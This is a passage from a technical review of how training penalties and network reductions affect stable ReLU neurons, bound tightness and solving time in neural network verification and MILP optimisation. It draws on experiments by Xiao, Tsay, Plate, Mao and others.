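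In two cases, however, the problem had no solution with the region-reduced networks. Plate and colleagues suspect that the cause is the network that predicts the product's shares of 30 types of hydrocarbon. The shares must add up to one, and the model computes the last share as whatever is left over. If the network slightly overestimates the other shares, nothing is left for the last one, and no plant design satisfies the constraints.

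The method's thresholds were chosen using ten networks from the same applications, so the method may perform somewhat worse on a new problem.

Another risk comes from how the method handles neurons it fixes as always on. The software it uses takes one activation function per layer, so these neurons keep their ReLUs and their 0/1 variables are fixed at 1 in the solver. In the MILP, a variable of 1 also forces the pre-activation to be at least zero. If an input outside the sample would turn the neuron off, the solver excludes that input, which may be the best solution. Replacing the neuron with its weighted sum would avoid this.

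### What a proof about the altered network says about the original

Any proof or counterexample about inputs in the domain holds for both the original and reduced networks if the reduction is exact. If the reduction changes the function the network computes, a property proved for the reduced network may be false for the original.

Suppose we replace R in the worked network with the line z/2 + 0.125. The output becomes

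y′ = x1 + x2 + 1.75 − 3B − C,

whose minimum over the unit square is −0.25, at (1, 0). A verifier can therefore prove that y′ > −0.3, but the original network gives −0.5 at the same point.

To carry a proof over from the simplified network to the original, we need a bound on the difference between their outputs that holds for every input in the domain. The line differs from R by at most 0.125 and y has a weight of −2 on R, so the outputs differ by at most 0.25. Since y′ ≥ −0.25, we get y ≥ −0.5, which proves the property from the previous section, y > −0.75.

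Such a bound on the output error gets looser in deeper networks, as the error passes through more weights. Placing the original and reduced networks side by side and subtracting their outputs gives a tighter bound. The combined network is also a ReLU network, so a verifier can bound the difference directly. An average error or an R² measured on a sample cannot replace a bound, because the largest error may lie between the sampled points.

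Counterexamples found on an altered network are easier to carry over, because we can check them by running them through the original network. An altered network can therefore help find violations even when it is inaccurate. Plate and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Pham and others in which heavily pruned networks, without retraining, helped solve verification problems faster. Similarly, if we find an optimal input with an altered network, we can compute its true value on the original, but we have no guarantee that it is the best input there.

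Zhong and colleagues describe earlier reductions that change the network's function, producing a smaller network whose possible outputs include all those of the original. A property proved for the smaller network also holds for the original, but a counterexample may not carry over, so a complete verifier that relies on such a network can no longer decide every property.

If we deploy the altered network, we should verify it directly rather than rely on proofs about the original. We should also measure its accuracy again and recompute its list of stable neurons. Shifting a bias in one layer changes the pre-activations in every later layer, so a neuron that was stable in the original may be unstable in the altered network.

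## Training networks to have more stable neurons

The methods described so far start with a trained network. If we train the network ourselves, we can add a penalty that favours stable neurons. Such penalties often reduce accuracy, and researchers have not settled how much of that reduction is unavoidable.

### How an ℓ1 penalty makes neurons stable

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss, such as the average error on the training data. ℓ1 regularisation adds to this loss λ times the sum of the absolute values of the weights, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. People mostly use it to avoid overfitting or to get sparse weights, but it also makes neurons stable.

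Take a first-layer neuron and a box with centre c and radius r. The neuron's pre-activation ranges over

w·c + b ± r·‖w‖₁,

where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of its weights. The neuron is stable if w·c + b is at least r·‖w‖₁ away from zero. The penalty shrinks ‖w‖₁ directly, which narrows the range, so the bias decides the sign more often. Later layers benefit too, because a neuron's interval is narrower if its inputs vary less.

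In the worked network, C's pre-activation x1 + x2 − 1 runs from −1 to 1 over the unit square. If we halve the weights and keep the bias, it runs from −1 to 0, and C is stably inactive. If we halve the bias as well, it runs from −0.5 to 0.5 and C is still unstable, so the weights have to shrink relative to the bias for C to become stable.

Adversarial training, which trains a network on the most harmful inputs that an attack can find near each training example, has a similar effect. In a linear network, changing each input by up to r changes an output by at most r·‖w‖₁, so resisting the worst change amounts to an ℓ1 penalty. Xiao and colleagues found that this was not enough on its own. They started from an adversarially trained MNIST classifier with 4,804 ReLUs and added other steps one at a time:

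| Training | Unstable ReLUs per image | Test accuracy | Average solving time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training only | 1,517.9 | 99.17% | 2,970 s |
| + ℓ1 penalty | 505.3 | 99.00% | 22.0 s |
| + weights below 0.001 set to zero | 502.7 | 98.99% | 11.7 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 278.2 | 98.94% | 6.4 s |

The ℓ1 penalty removed two-thirds of the unstable neurons and lowered accuracy by 0.17 points. Setting tiny weights to zero barely changed the number of unstable neurons but nearly halved the solving time, so sparse weights help the solver apart from any effect on neuron stability. The first time in the table is not quite comparable with the others, because it covers 100 images with a limit of an hour each, whereas the others cover 10,000 images with a limit of 120 seconds.

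A very strong penalty can undo the gain. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (Tsay, 2026) trained small networks to approximate standard test functions, then minimised their outputs with an MILP solver. For one function, with λ = 0.001, interval bounds left about 85 of the 125 neurons in a five-layer network undecided. With λ = 0.01, they left all 125 undecided, and the average error over three functions was about 1,500 times that of networks trained without a penalty. The penalty also covers the biases, so weights and biases may have shrunk together, as in the second version of C.

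### The ReLU stability loss

Xiao and colleagues designed a penalty for stability itself. If l and u are bounds on a neuron's pre-activation, sign(u)·sign(l) is 1 when both bounds have the same sign and −1 when the neuron is undecided. Subtracting this product from the training objective would reward stable neurons. But the product is constant almost everywhere, so its gradient is zero and training cannot use it. They therefore replace it with a smooth function, the ReLU stability loss or RS loss:

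−tanh(1 + u·l)

The function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1. The loss is close to −1 for a clearly stable neuron and close to 1 for a neuron whose range extends far on both sides of zero. Here are its values for the worked network over the unit square:

| Neuron | Actual status | Loss with true ranges | Loss with interval bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stably active | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| B | unstable | 0 | 0 |
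| C | unstable | 0 | 0 |
| D | stably inactive | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| P | stably active | −0.99 | +0.64 |
| Q | stably inactive | −0.85 | −0.04 |
| R | unstable | −0.64 | −0.24 |

With true ranges, the three unstable neurons have the highest losses. With interval bounds, P has the highest loss even though it is stable, because its interval runs from −0.5 to 3.5 and the product of the bounds is −1.75. Training would then change P's weights for no benefit.

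The loss also depends on scale. If we halve the weights and bias of B, its range shrinks to −0.5 to 0.5 and its loss falls from 0 to −0.64, but B is as unstable as before. The loss also gives training practically no signal about neurons with wide ranges, because its slope there is almost zero. For example, a neuron that ranges from −5 to 5 has u·l = −25, where the slope of tanh is below 10⁻¹⁹. The loss works best on neurons whose u·l is near −1.

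Despite the problem with P, Xiao and colleagues use interval bounds during training. LPs would give tighter bounds, but training would have to solve them for every neuron and image at every step. Interval arithmetic needs only matrix multiplications, through which ordinary training software can compute gradients. And because interval bounds are valid, the loss applies to every unstable neuron. They used their improved interval method for the smaller networks and plain intervals for the larger ones, to save memory. (The paper prints the bounds on the input the wrong way round: the lower bound should be x − ε and the upper bound x + ε.)

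### What the loss achieved

Xiao and colleagues trained pairs of classifiers, one with the RS loss and one without, and used the ℓ1 penalty and the pruning steps for both. The verifier had 120 seconds per image. Proved accuracy is the share of test images for which the verifier proved that no allowed change leads to a wrong answer.

| Data set and radius | Unstable ReLUs | Test accuracy (%) | Proved accuracy (%) | Solving time (s) |
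|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 278.2 → 101.0 | 98.94 → 98.68 | 91.58 → 94.33 | 6.43 → 0.49 |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 198.3 → 108.4 | 98.40 → 98.10 | 86.45 → 89.79 | 9.41 → 1.13 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 160.9 → 101.5 | 97.75 → 97.33 | 77.99 → 80.68 | 11.80 → 2.78 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 360.0 → 234.3 | 64.64 → 61.12 | 45.53 → 45.93 | 21.75 → 13.50 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 665.9 → 54.2 | 50.69 → 40.45 | 7.09 → 20.27 | 82.91 → 22.33 |

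On MNIST, verification became 4 to 13 times faster, and test accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. With about four times the weight on the loss, the network for radius 0.1 had 16 per cent as many unstable ReLUs as the network trained without the loss. Verification was 65 times faster, but test accuracy was 1.00 percentage point lower. On CIFAR-10, verification became only 1.6 to 3.7 times faster.

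In the last row of the table, proved accuracy nearly tripled, but the network probably did not become more robust. Its accuracy under a strong attack fell from 31.28 to 26.78 per cent. Based on the verifier's results, the new network is robust on between 20.27 and 22.74 per cent of images. The old network's share could be anywhere from 7.09 per cent, the proved figure, to 31.28 per cent, its accuracy under attack. The RS loss made a much larger part of the network's robustness provable but lowered test accuracy by ten points.

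### Certified training

Certified training minimises an upper bound on the loss that holds for every input in the box, whereas adversarial training minimises the loss at the worst input that an attack finds. The most common version computes the output bounds with interval bound propagation (IBP). Training usually starts with a radius of zero and increases it gradually, because the bounds on an untrained network are too loose to be useful.

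IBP training reduces the number of unstable neurons, even though its loss has no term that counts them. Narrow output bounds require narrow bounds in the hidden layers, which make neurons stable for the same reasons an ℓ1 penalty does. IBP training can also over-regularise the network. *Certified Training* (2022) found that most linear and convolutional layers widen a box by a factor of 10 to 100, so the looseness of the bounds can dominate the loss.

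Newer methods reduce this effect by giving up the guarantee during training, and a verifier then checks the finished network:

- SABR, the method introduced in *Certified Training*, runs an attack and propagates only a small box around the input it finds.
- TAPS uses interval bounds for the first part of the network and an attack for the rest.
- MTL-IBP minimises a weighted average of the attack loss and the IBP loss.

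Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, retrained the main methods with the same seven-layer architecture, verifier and tuning effort. The version of their benchmark published at the ICML conference in 2025 gives the following test and certified accuracies, in per cent:

| Data set and radius | IBP: test, certified | Best method: test, certified |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.87, 98.26 | TAPS: 99.16, 98.52 |
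| MNIST, 0.3 | 98.54, 93.80 | TAPS: 98.56, 93.95 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 67.49, 55.99 | MTL-IBP: 78.82, 64.41 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 48.51, 35.28 | MTL-IBP: 54.28, 35.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 26.77, 19.82 | MTL-IBP: 35.97, 27.73 |

At the larger radii, the newer methods barely improve on IBP's certified accuracy once IBP is tuned properly, although they have higher test accuracy on CIFAR-10. The table covers only one architecture. SortNet, a different kind of network that limits by design how much its output can change, had reached a certified accuracy of 40.39 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 by 2022.

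On the same benchmark, an adversarially trained network resisted attacks on 72.41 per cent of CIFAR-10 images with perturbations of up to 2/255, but the verifier certified none of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds per image.

Certified training has reached much higher certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 than Xiao and colleagues proved with the RS loss, though the comparison is inexact because the networks, verifiers and time limits differ. Adding the RS loss to certified training does not seem to help. Shi, Wang and colleagues (*Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, 2021) cite a study by Lee and others that found no improvement from it.

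### Which neurons become inactive

IBP training favours inactive neurons over active ones because turning a neuron off is the easiest way to tighten the bounds. In the worked network, over the unit square, A's output varies by 2, B's and C's by 1, and D's by 0, so A adds twice the size of its outgoing weight to the width of each interval in the second layer, while D adds nothing. Shi and colleagues found that IBP-trained networks have far too many inactive neurons, particularly when training raises the radius quickly. An inactive neuron contributes nothing to the classification and receives no gradient that could turn it on again.

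The first of the three proposed changes is to use smaller starting weights. With random weights, each layer multiplies the average interval width by (n/2)·E|w|, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron and E|w| is the average size of a weight. For the widely used Xavier initialisation this factor is √n/4, or about 45 for a layer with 32,768 inputs. Drawing the weights from a normal distribution with standard deviation √(2π)/n makes the factor exactly 1.

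They also put batch normalisation before every ReLU to recentre and rescale the pre-activations, and add a penalty during the early epochs to keep the bounds tight and the active and inactive neurons in balance. With these changes, training for 160 epochs gave a certified accuracy of 34.97 per cent on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. An earlier method had used 2,000 epochs.

Recentring pre-activations moves many of them closer to zero, where neurons are more likely to be unstable. Good certified training therefore does not simply maximise the number of stable neurons.

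Mao and colleagues measured both properties on MNIST. To estimate the share of unstable neurons, they ran 50 randomly perturbed copies of each image through the network and counted the neurons that switched, which gives a lower limit. At radius 0.1, the IBP network had about a third as many switching neurons as a network from EDAC, a leading adversarial training method. For the certified networks, the sampled share was close to the upper limit from interval bounds, so both figures are probably accurate.

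The share of active neurons was less predictable. At radius 0.1, TAPS and MTL-IBP had more inactive neurons than plain IBP but higher test and certified accuracy, so having many inactive neurons is not always harmful. At radius 0.3, they kept more neurons active than IBP did. On CIFAR-10 at the larger radius, none of the certified methods kept many neurons active, which Mao and colleagues regard as an unsolved problem.

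### Penalties for networks inside optimisation problems

A network inside an optimisation problem needs bounds over its full input range, and there is no correct class to protect. Tsay proposes three penalties for this case:

- The width penalty is the average of u − l over all hidden neurons.
- The distance penalty is zero for a neuron that the bounds prove stable, and otherwise the smaller of |l| and u, which is how far the nearer bound must move to make the neuron stable.
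- The relaxation-gap penalty compares the network's true output at a training input with the lowest output that the LP relaxation allows there.

In the worked network, with interval bounds over the unit square, the distance penalty is 1 for B and C, 0.8 for Q, and 0.5 for P and R. P has the highest RS loss but one of the smallest distance penalties among the undecided neurons. The slope of the distance penalty also doesn't depend on how wide the range is.

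At the centre of the square, the network outputs 2.5. If we keep the input fixed there and let the 0/1 variables take fractional values, the output can fall to 0.5, even with exact bounds on every neuron, so the relaxation gap there is 2.

Computing the gap takes one LP per training input. The solver returns dual variables, which measure how much the optimum changes when a constraint changes. Tsay uses them to get the gradient without further solving. This gradient treats l and u as constants, although they also depend on the weights. Adding the width penalty roughly makes up for this omission.

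The table shows results for five-layer networks of 125 neurons that approximate the peaks function, all with λ = 0.001. The error is the test error relative to networks without a penalty, averaged over three test functions.

| Penalty | Undecided neurons | Average solving time | Relative error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 124.9 | over 1,800 s | 1 |
| ℓ1 | 75.8 | 125 s | 352 |
| RS loss | 115.0 | 1,774 s | 1.00 |
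| Distance | 67.4 | 0.57 s | 1.34 |
| Width | 64.7 | 0.17 s | 1.75 |
| Relaxation gap | 124.8 | 124 s | 2.17 |
| Width and relaxation gap | 59.4 | 0.12 s | 3.75 |

The same λ does not make the penalties equally strong, because the ℓ1 penalty sums over all weights while the width and distance penalties average over neurons. The table therefore does not show that ℓ1 is hundreds of times less accurate. With a λ ten times smaller, the width penalty lowered the average error to 0.78 times the unpenalised value, and the peaks problem still took only 2.1 seconds.

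The RS loss had little effect here, and raising λ to 0.01 still left 111 neurons undecided. Tsay attributes this to a weak gradient signal. The loss's slope vanishes for wide pre-activation ranges, which would explain the weak signal, since these ranges are much wider over a full input domain than over a small box around an image.

The relaxation-gap penalty nearly closed the gap but left the neurons undecided, and the solver still had to split many of them. But in a two-layer network for the same function, it cut the solving time from 2.4 to 0.05 seconds with all 50 neurons still undecided. So a tight relaxation can make up for many undecided neurons in a shallow network, but not reliably in a deep one. The penalty also makes training 4 to 11 times slower, while the width and distance penalties make it at most 3 times slower.

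Tsay also tested a larger problem, choosing which of 50 facilities to open when customer demand is uncertain. The networks predict the distribution of the cost of serving customers. Without a penalty, the five-layer network had 125 undecided neurons, and solving the problem took 702 seconds on average. With the width penalty at λ = 0.01, the network had 19 undecided neurons, solving took 0.19 seconds, and the prediction error was slightly lower.

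The fastest solving times can be misleading. On the three-layer networks for this problem, ℓ1 with λ = 0.01 gave a time of 0.03 seconds, but the prediction error was ten times the baseline because the network had become almost constant. At nearly equal error, which is the fairer comparison, the width penalty with λ = 0.01 was about five times as fast as ℓ1 with λ = 0.0001 (0.10 versus 0.54 seconds).

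### Why accuracy falls

Xiao and colleagues offer two explanations for why stability training lowers accuracy. One is that the network needs its non-linearity. They suggest that a robust CIFAR-10 classifier may need more unstable ReLUs than an MNIST classifier. The other is that interval bounds label some stable neurons as undecided, so the loss constrains them unnecessarily, as it does with P.

Their own CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 support the first explanation. The network without the RS loss had 666 unstable neurons and a test accuracy of 50.69 per cent. The version trained with plain intervals had 278 unstable neurons and 46.19 per cent accuracy, and the version trained with improved intervals had 54 unstable neurons and 40.45 per cent accuracy. The version with tighter bounds lost more accuracy, whereas it should have lost less if loose bounds were the main cause. But the two versions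 also used different batch sizes, so the bounds may not explain the whole difference.

Shallow networks also seem to have few wrongly penalised neurons. According to the counts in the section on bound propagation, using improved intervals would have wrongly penalised only about a dozen stable neurons in the MNIST classifier trained for radius 0.1 without the RS loss.

Plain intervals did worse on MNIST at the larger radii. At radius 0.2, the network trained with them had 217 unstable neurons, compared with 198 without the RS loss and 108 with improved intervals. Test accuracy was about the same with both kinds of intervals. The pattern was similar at radius 0.3. Loose bounds can therefore make the RS loss ineffective even when they do not reduce accuracy.

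The strongest evidence for the second explanation comes from certified training. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, *Certified Training* reports that replacing the full box with a small one raised test accuracy from 66.84 to 79.24 per cent and certified accuracy from 52.85 to 62.84 per cent. Much of the accuracy loss under IBP was evidently unnecessary for robustness. Only the most precise verifier, MN-BaB, could certify more images on the less regularised networks, while interval bounds certified fewer as the training box shrank.

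Mao and colleagues found that, across methods, the networks with the highest certified accuracy at small radii had the loosest interval bounds compared with the best possible bounds. At large radii, they found no clear relation.

Training with tighter bounds does not always improve certified accuracy. In the *CTBENCH* comparison on CIFAR-10, CROWN-IBP certified slightly more images than IBP at 2/255 (57.11 against 55.99 per cent) but fewer at 8/255 (32.59 against 35.28). Earlier work cited by Mao and colleagues attributes such results to tighter bounds making the training loss less smooth and harder to minimise.

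No experiment cleanly separates the two explanations. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) treats unstable neurons as a likely cause of the extra errors in certified training, but notes that we cannot change the number of unstable neurons while keeping the rest of the network fixed.

Loose bounds probably explain much of the loss of accuracy at small radii, where less regularisation improves both standard and certified accuracy. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, several ways of relaxing the regularisation have left certified accuracy almost unchanged, so the loss there probably has more to do with the task. Robustness itself also reduces accuracy. Adversarial training at that radius lowers test accuracy from 91.27 to 78.71 per cent, even though it uses no bounds.

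### Choosing the weight on the penalty

The ℓ1 penalty is a good first method to try because it is easy to add and gave the largest single reduction in the experiments of Xiao and colleagues. They raised its weight to the highest value that did not reduce test accuracy, 0.00002 on MNIST and 0.00001 on CIFAR-10. The reported accuracies are slightly optimistic because they used the test set to choose the weight. A separate validation set avoids this problem.

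The next step is to add a stability or width penalty and try several weights, each a few times larger than the last. For each weight, you can record the validation accuracy, the number of undecided neurons and the solving time, using the verifier and bounds you will finally use. A weight that works well with interval bounds may be larger than necessary for a verifier that uses CROWN or LPs. For verification, the best weight is the one with the highest proved accuracy. If you want to optimise over the network, you can set the largest acceptable error first and then choose the network that solves fastest within it.

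Penalty weights reported in papers are only rough starting points, because the right value depends on the scale of the main loss, the number of neurons, and whether the code sums or averages the penalty. For the RS loss, Xiao and colleagues settled on weights of 0.0001 to 0.00012 on MNIST and 0.001 to 0.002 on CIFAR-10.

If accuracy drops too far, a larger network may be a better remedy than a smaller penalty. For MNIST at radius 0.1, Xiao and colleagues used the RS loss to train a six-layer network that had about 120 unstable neurons and a test accuracy of 98.95 per cent, compared with 101 and 98.68 per cent for the smaller network. Solving was also faster for the larger network, at 0.27 seconds per image, but computing its bounds took 157 seconds instead of 5. At radius 0.3, the larger network's proved accuracy was only 59.60 per cent, compared with 80.68 per cent for the smaller one.

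It also helps to introduce the penalty gradually. On CIFAR-10, Xiao and colleagues used the RS loss only for the last fifth of training, to save time, and certified training increases the radius step by step. Counting inactive neurons separately during training can reveal when most of a layer is off for every image. In that case, a lower penalty weight or batch normalisation may bring some of its neurons back into use.

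The penalty should use bounds computed over the same input domain as the later proof. Xiao and colleagues compute the bounds on boxes around training images, which suits verification. For exact compression, the bounds should cover the whole input domain, as Tsay's do.

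## How many neurons are stable in practice, and what the number predicts

The published share of stable neurons ranges from almost none to more than 99 per cent. This variation comes much more from the domain and the training method than from the size of the network.

### Measured shares

The table collects results from work described in earlier sections. Where a paper gives the number of unstable or remaining ReLUs, the share is calculated from that number and the total. Every share is a lower limit because bounding methods can miss stable neurons, and the figures from Serra and colleagues count only the neurons that exact compression removed, not the stably active ones it had to keep.

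| Source | Network | Domain | Proof method | Training | Share stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tjeng and colleagues | MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs | radius 0.1 | intervals, then LPs | to resist changes of 0.1 | 97.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | MNIST, 4,804 ReLUs | radius 0.1 | LPs | adversarial | 68.4% |
| Xiao and colleagues | same | radius 0.1 | LPs | adversarial, ℓ1 | 89.5% |
| Xiao and colleagues | same | radius 0.1 | LPs | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning, RS loss | 97.9% |
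| Xiao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 6,244 ReLUs | radius 8/255 | LPs | adversarial, ℓ1, pruning | 89.3% |
| Xiao and colleagues | same | radius 8/255 | LPs | the same, with RS loss | 99.1% |
| Zhong and colleagues | MNIST, 1,536 ReLUs | small boxes | CROWN | ordinary | 35% |
| Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-10, 14,436 ReLUs | small boxes | CROWN | ordinary | 47% |
| Zhong and colleagues | CIFAR-100, 286,820 ReLUs | small boxes | CROWN | to resist small changes | 97% |
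| Serra and colleagues | MNIST, 200 ReLUs | all valid images | exact (ISA) | ordinary | 0% |
| Serra and colleagues | same | all valid images | exact (ISA) | ℓ1 of 0.0002 | 18% |
| Tsay | peaks function, 125 ReLUs | full input range | intervals | ordinary | 0.1% |
| Tsay | same | full input range | intervals | ℓ1 of 0.001 | 39% |

The share of stable neurons can differ widely between networks of the same size. The network from *Clip-and-Verify* has as many hidden neurons as the CIFAR-10 network in the table, but only 74 to 87 per cent of them are stable.

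### Depth, radius, width and penalty

A single share for a whole network can hide large differences between layers. Xiao and colleagues give unstable counts by layer for the three MNIST classifiers they trained without the RS loss, one for each radius. These are the corresponding stable shares:

| Layer | Radius 0.1 | Radius 0.2 | Radius 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, 3,136 neurons | 98.1% | 99.4% | 98.8% |
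| Second, 1,568 neurons | 88.2% | 90.9% | 94.7% |
| Third, 100 neurons | 68.3% | 62.1% | 59.3% |
| Whole network | 94.2% | 95.9% | 96.7% |

The share of stable neurons falls with depth in all three networks. Part of the reason may be that the first two layers are convolutional. A neuron in the first layer depends on only a small patch of the image, so a small change to every pixel usually moves its pre-activation less than that of a neuron connected to the whole image.

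In the bottom row, more neurons are stable at larger radii, but each column is a different network, trained to withstand its own radius. Enlarging the box for a fixed network can never make more neurons stable. The increase comes from the second layer. In the third layer, fewer neurons are stable as the radius grows, but that layer has too few neurons to affect the total.

These shares also include neurons that Xiao and colleagues made linear themselves through ReLU pruning.

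Wider networks seem to have a larger share of neurons that are stable over the whole input domain. In the 2020 compression experiments on MNIST, with the same ℓ1 penalty, the share of removable neurons was nearly twice as large in networks with two layers of 50 neurons as in networks with two layers of 25.

The same penalty strength can give different results in different papers, even papers by the same group. With two layers of 100 neurons and a nominal penalty of 0.0001, compression removed 14.9 per cent of the neurons in the 2020 paper but 3.4 per cent in the 2021 paper by Serra and colleagues, with almost the same test accuracy (98.12 against 98.14 per cent). The two experiments may have scaled the penalty differently.

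### Comparing training options

The 2025 study by Plate and colleagues is the broadest comparison of how training affects stability, region counts and solving time together. They trained networks with 1 to 10 hidden layers of 25 or 50 neurons to approximate three functions of two inputs, each with several local minima (peaks, Ackley's function and Himmelblau's function). They used ordinary ReLUs and clipped ReLUs, whose output is capped at 2 or 5, and six ℓ1 strengths from 0 to 0.001, for a total of 1,080 networks. They trained another 240 with dropout on the peaks function. They then gave an MILP solver 300 seconds to minimise each network's output.

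Each row below compares networks trained with an option to networks that differ only in that option. Changes in the stable share are in percentage points. Regions, bound width and time are ratios, so 0.5 means half as much.

| Option | Stable share | Regions | Bound width | Solving time | Solved with and without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 10⁻³ | +37.9 | 0.28 | 0.009 | 0.03 | 349 and 151 of 360 |
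| ℓ1, 10⁻⁴ | +21.6 | 0.46 | 0.024 | 0.06 | 358 and 151 of 360 |
| ℓ1, 10⁻⁵ | +12.2 | 0.82 | 0.052 | 0.11 | 352 and 151 of 360 |
| ℓ1, 10⁻⁶ | +14.6 | 1.09 | 0.133 | 0.21 | 326 and 151 of 360 |
| ℓ1, 10⁻⁷ | +21.3 | 1.00 | 0.261 | 0.28 | 287 and 151 of 360 |
| Cap of 2 | +2.9 | 1.09 | 0.415 | 0.93 | 609 and 608 of 720 |
| Cap of 5 | +1.1 | 1.06 | 0.560 | 0.97 | 606 and 608 of 720 |
| Dropout, 10% | −20.4 | 4.10 | 12.8 | 5.83 | 146 and 217 of 240 |
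| Dropout, 20% | −21.0 | 3.51 | 15.4 | 4.85 | 152 and 217 of 240 |

The totals in the last column are twice the number of networks, apparently because Plate and colleagues solved each problem once with interval bounds and once with LP bounds. The time ratios cover only problems that the solver finished both with and without a penalty. It finished fewer than half without one, so the ratios leave out most of the hard problems and probably understate how much the penalty helps.

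ℓ1 regularisation was by far the most effective option. For networks with 50 neurons per layer, the solver finished no unregularised problem with more than four hidden layers, and moderate penalties made almost all of them solvable. Large penalties made the networks less accurate, especially on Ackley's function, though moderate ones sometimes improved accuracy on test data.

Clipping helped little. It narrows the bounds, but the cap adds a second 0/1 variable per neuron. A clipped neuron whose pre-activation is always positive may still reach the cap, so it can be non-linear even though the usual sign test counts it as stable.

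Dropout made networks harder for the solver to handle. It forces a network to spread its computation over redundant neurons, and the networks trained with it had about four times as many linear regions and far fewer stable neurons.

Among the ℓ1 rows, the stable share predicts solving time poorly. Penalties of 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁴ raised it by almost the same amount, but the stronger one cut solving time nearly five times as much. The average stable share first falls and then rises as the penalty grows, although Plate and colleagues write that stronger penalties lead to more stable neurons.

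Bound width predicts solving time better, since the five penalties fall in the same order whether ranked by width or by time. But width is not the cause by itself, because rescaling the weights, which narrows the bounds without making any more neurons stable, cut solving time by only 6 per cent. Rescaling changes the units in which we measure a pre-activation. The triangle around the ReLU shrinks, but the outgoing weights grow to match, so the relaxation of the output is as loose as before.

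### More regions, less time

If region counts determined solving time, a penalty of 10⁻⁶ should have slowed the solver slightly. It made the solver almost five times faster. The 2026 study by Plate and colleagues has a clearer case. Besides the five unregularised peaks networks from the section on removing neurons, they trained five with an ℓ1 penalty of 10⁻⁵ and compressed them with the same three methods. The table gives average region counts and times:

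| Network | Regions | Solving time | Solving time with LP bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, original | 6,717 | 146.5 s | 49.3 s |
| ℓ1, original | 8,560 | 10.2 s | 3.3 s |
| ℓ1, region-reduced | 7,045 | 10.4 s | 1.6 s |
| ℓ1, student | 5,422 | 20.0 s | 4.1 s |
| ℓ1, pruned | 4,232 | 24.9 s | 8.2 s |

The regularised originals had 27 per cent more regions than the unregularised ones, but the solver was 14 times faster on them. Among the regularised networks, with default bounds, the solver took longer on networks with fewer regions. Among the unregularised networks, it took less time on those with fewer regions, as expected, so the count does give some information about solving time when the training is the same.

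The number of regions can be a misleading guide to how much work the solver does. It is an upper limit on the number of fully split cases that contain an input, but the solver, like a verifier, discards a whole case, with all the regions inside it, once its bound is good enough. With good bounds, the solver can stop long before it reaches that limit.

An ℓ1 penalty narrows the pre-activation ranges, which can help the solver. A neuron whose range still crosses zero has a smaller triangle relaxation, and a neuron whose range no longer crosses zero doesn't need a 0/1 variable.

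The data cannot show how much each effect contributes. Plate and colleagues report no stable-neuron counts for the networks in the table, and in their 2025 study the two quantities changed together. Using LP bounds made both sets of original networks about three times faster to solve, so the gap between them stayed at a factor of 14 or 15. The regularised networks' advantage therefore does not come only from unusually loose interval bounds on the others. But LP bounds change both the number of stable neurons and the size of the triangles, so this comparison does not separate the two effects either. Sparser weights are a third possible cause, because they make each LP smaller.

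To separate the effects, one could run the LPs, fix the 0/1 variables of the neurons they prove stable, and keep the loose interval bounds on all the others. Any further gain from adding the tight bounds would then come from the smaller triangles. Tsay already showed with a relaxation-gap penalty that smaller triangles can be enough on a shallow network.

### Unstable counts and verification time

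For a given architecture, data set and radius, the number of unstable neurons predicts verification time fairly well. Xiao and colleagues trained six versions of their smaller MNIST classifier for radius 0.1. The fewer unstable ReLUs a version had, the shorter its average solving time, which fell from 2,970 seconds with 1,518 unstable ReLUs to 0.49 seconds with 101. The same pattern holds for their smaller CIFAR-10 classifiers at both radii.

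On MNIST at radius 0.3, the network with more unstable ReLUs was faster to verify. The network trained with plain intervals and the RS loss had 179 unstable ReLUs and took 6.4 seconds to verify, while the one trained without the RS loss had 161 and took 11.8 seconds.

Unstable ReLU counts are much less reliable for comparing verification times across tasks. One CIFAR-10 classifier had 54 unstable ReLUs per image at radius 8/255 and took 22.3 seconds on average, while the MNIST classifier with 278 took 6.4 seconds. On CIFAR-10 at the same radius, a larger network with 247 unstable ReLUs took 20.1 seconds. These averages count each image that ran out of time as 120 seconds, so a few hard images can dominate them. Xiao and colleagues also saw individual problems that took a long time despite having few 0/1 variables, and they left the reason as an open question.

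### Stable neurons and accuracy

Serra and colleagues tested whether a network's accuracy predicts how much it can be compressed. They trained classifiers with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, compressed them exactly, and fitted a straight line relating test accuracy to the number of neurons left. The R² was 0.69 on MNIST, 0.91 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CIFAR-100. They concluded that accuracy is a good proxy for compressibility.

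They left out the networks that exact compression could not shrink, which had no ℓ1 penalty or a very small one. Their MNIST averages suggest why:

| ℓ1 penalty | Test accuracy | Neurons removed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.92% | 0% |
| 0.00005 | 98.06% | 0.1% |
| 0.000075 | 98.13% | 1.1% |
| 0.0001 | 98.12% | 3.4% |
| 0.00015 | 97.9% | 12% |
| 0.0002 | 97.91% | 18% |
| 0.0003 | 97.64% | 24% |
| 0.0004 | 97.28% | 23% |

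As the penalty rises from zero to 0.000075, accuracy improves and almost no neurons become removable. After that, accuracy falls as more neurons become removable. A straight line fits the second part but not the whole curve, so including the uncompressible networks would have weakened the fit. These networks also can't be identified from accuracy alone, because a network with 97.9 per cent accuracy might have no removable neurons or 18 per cent.

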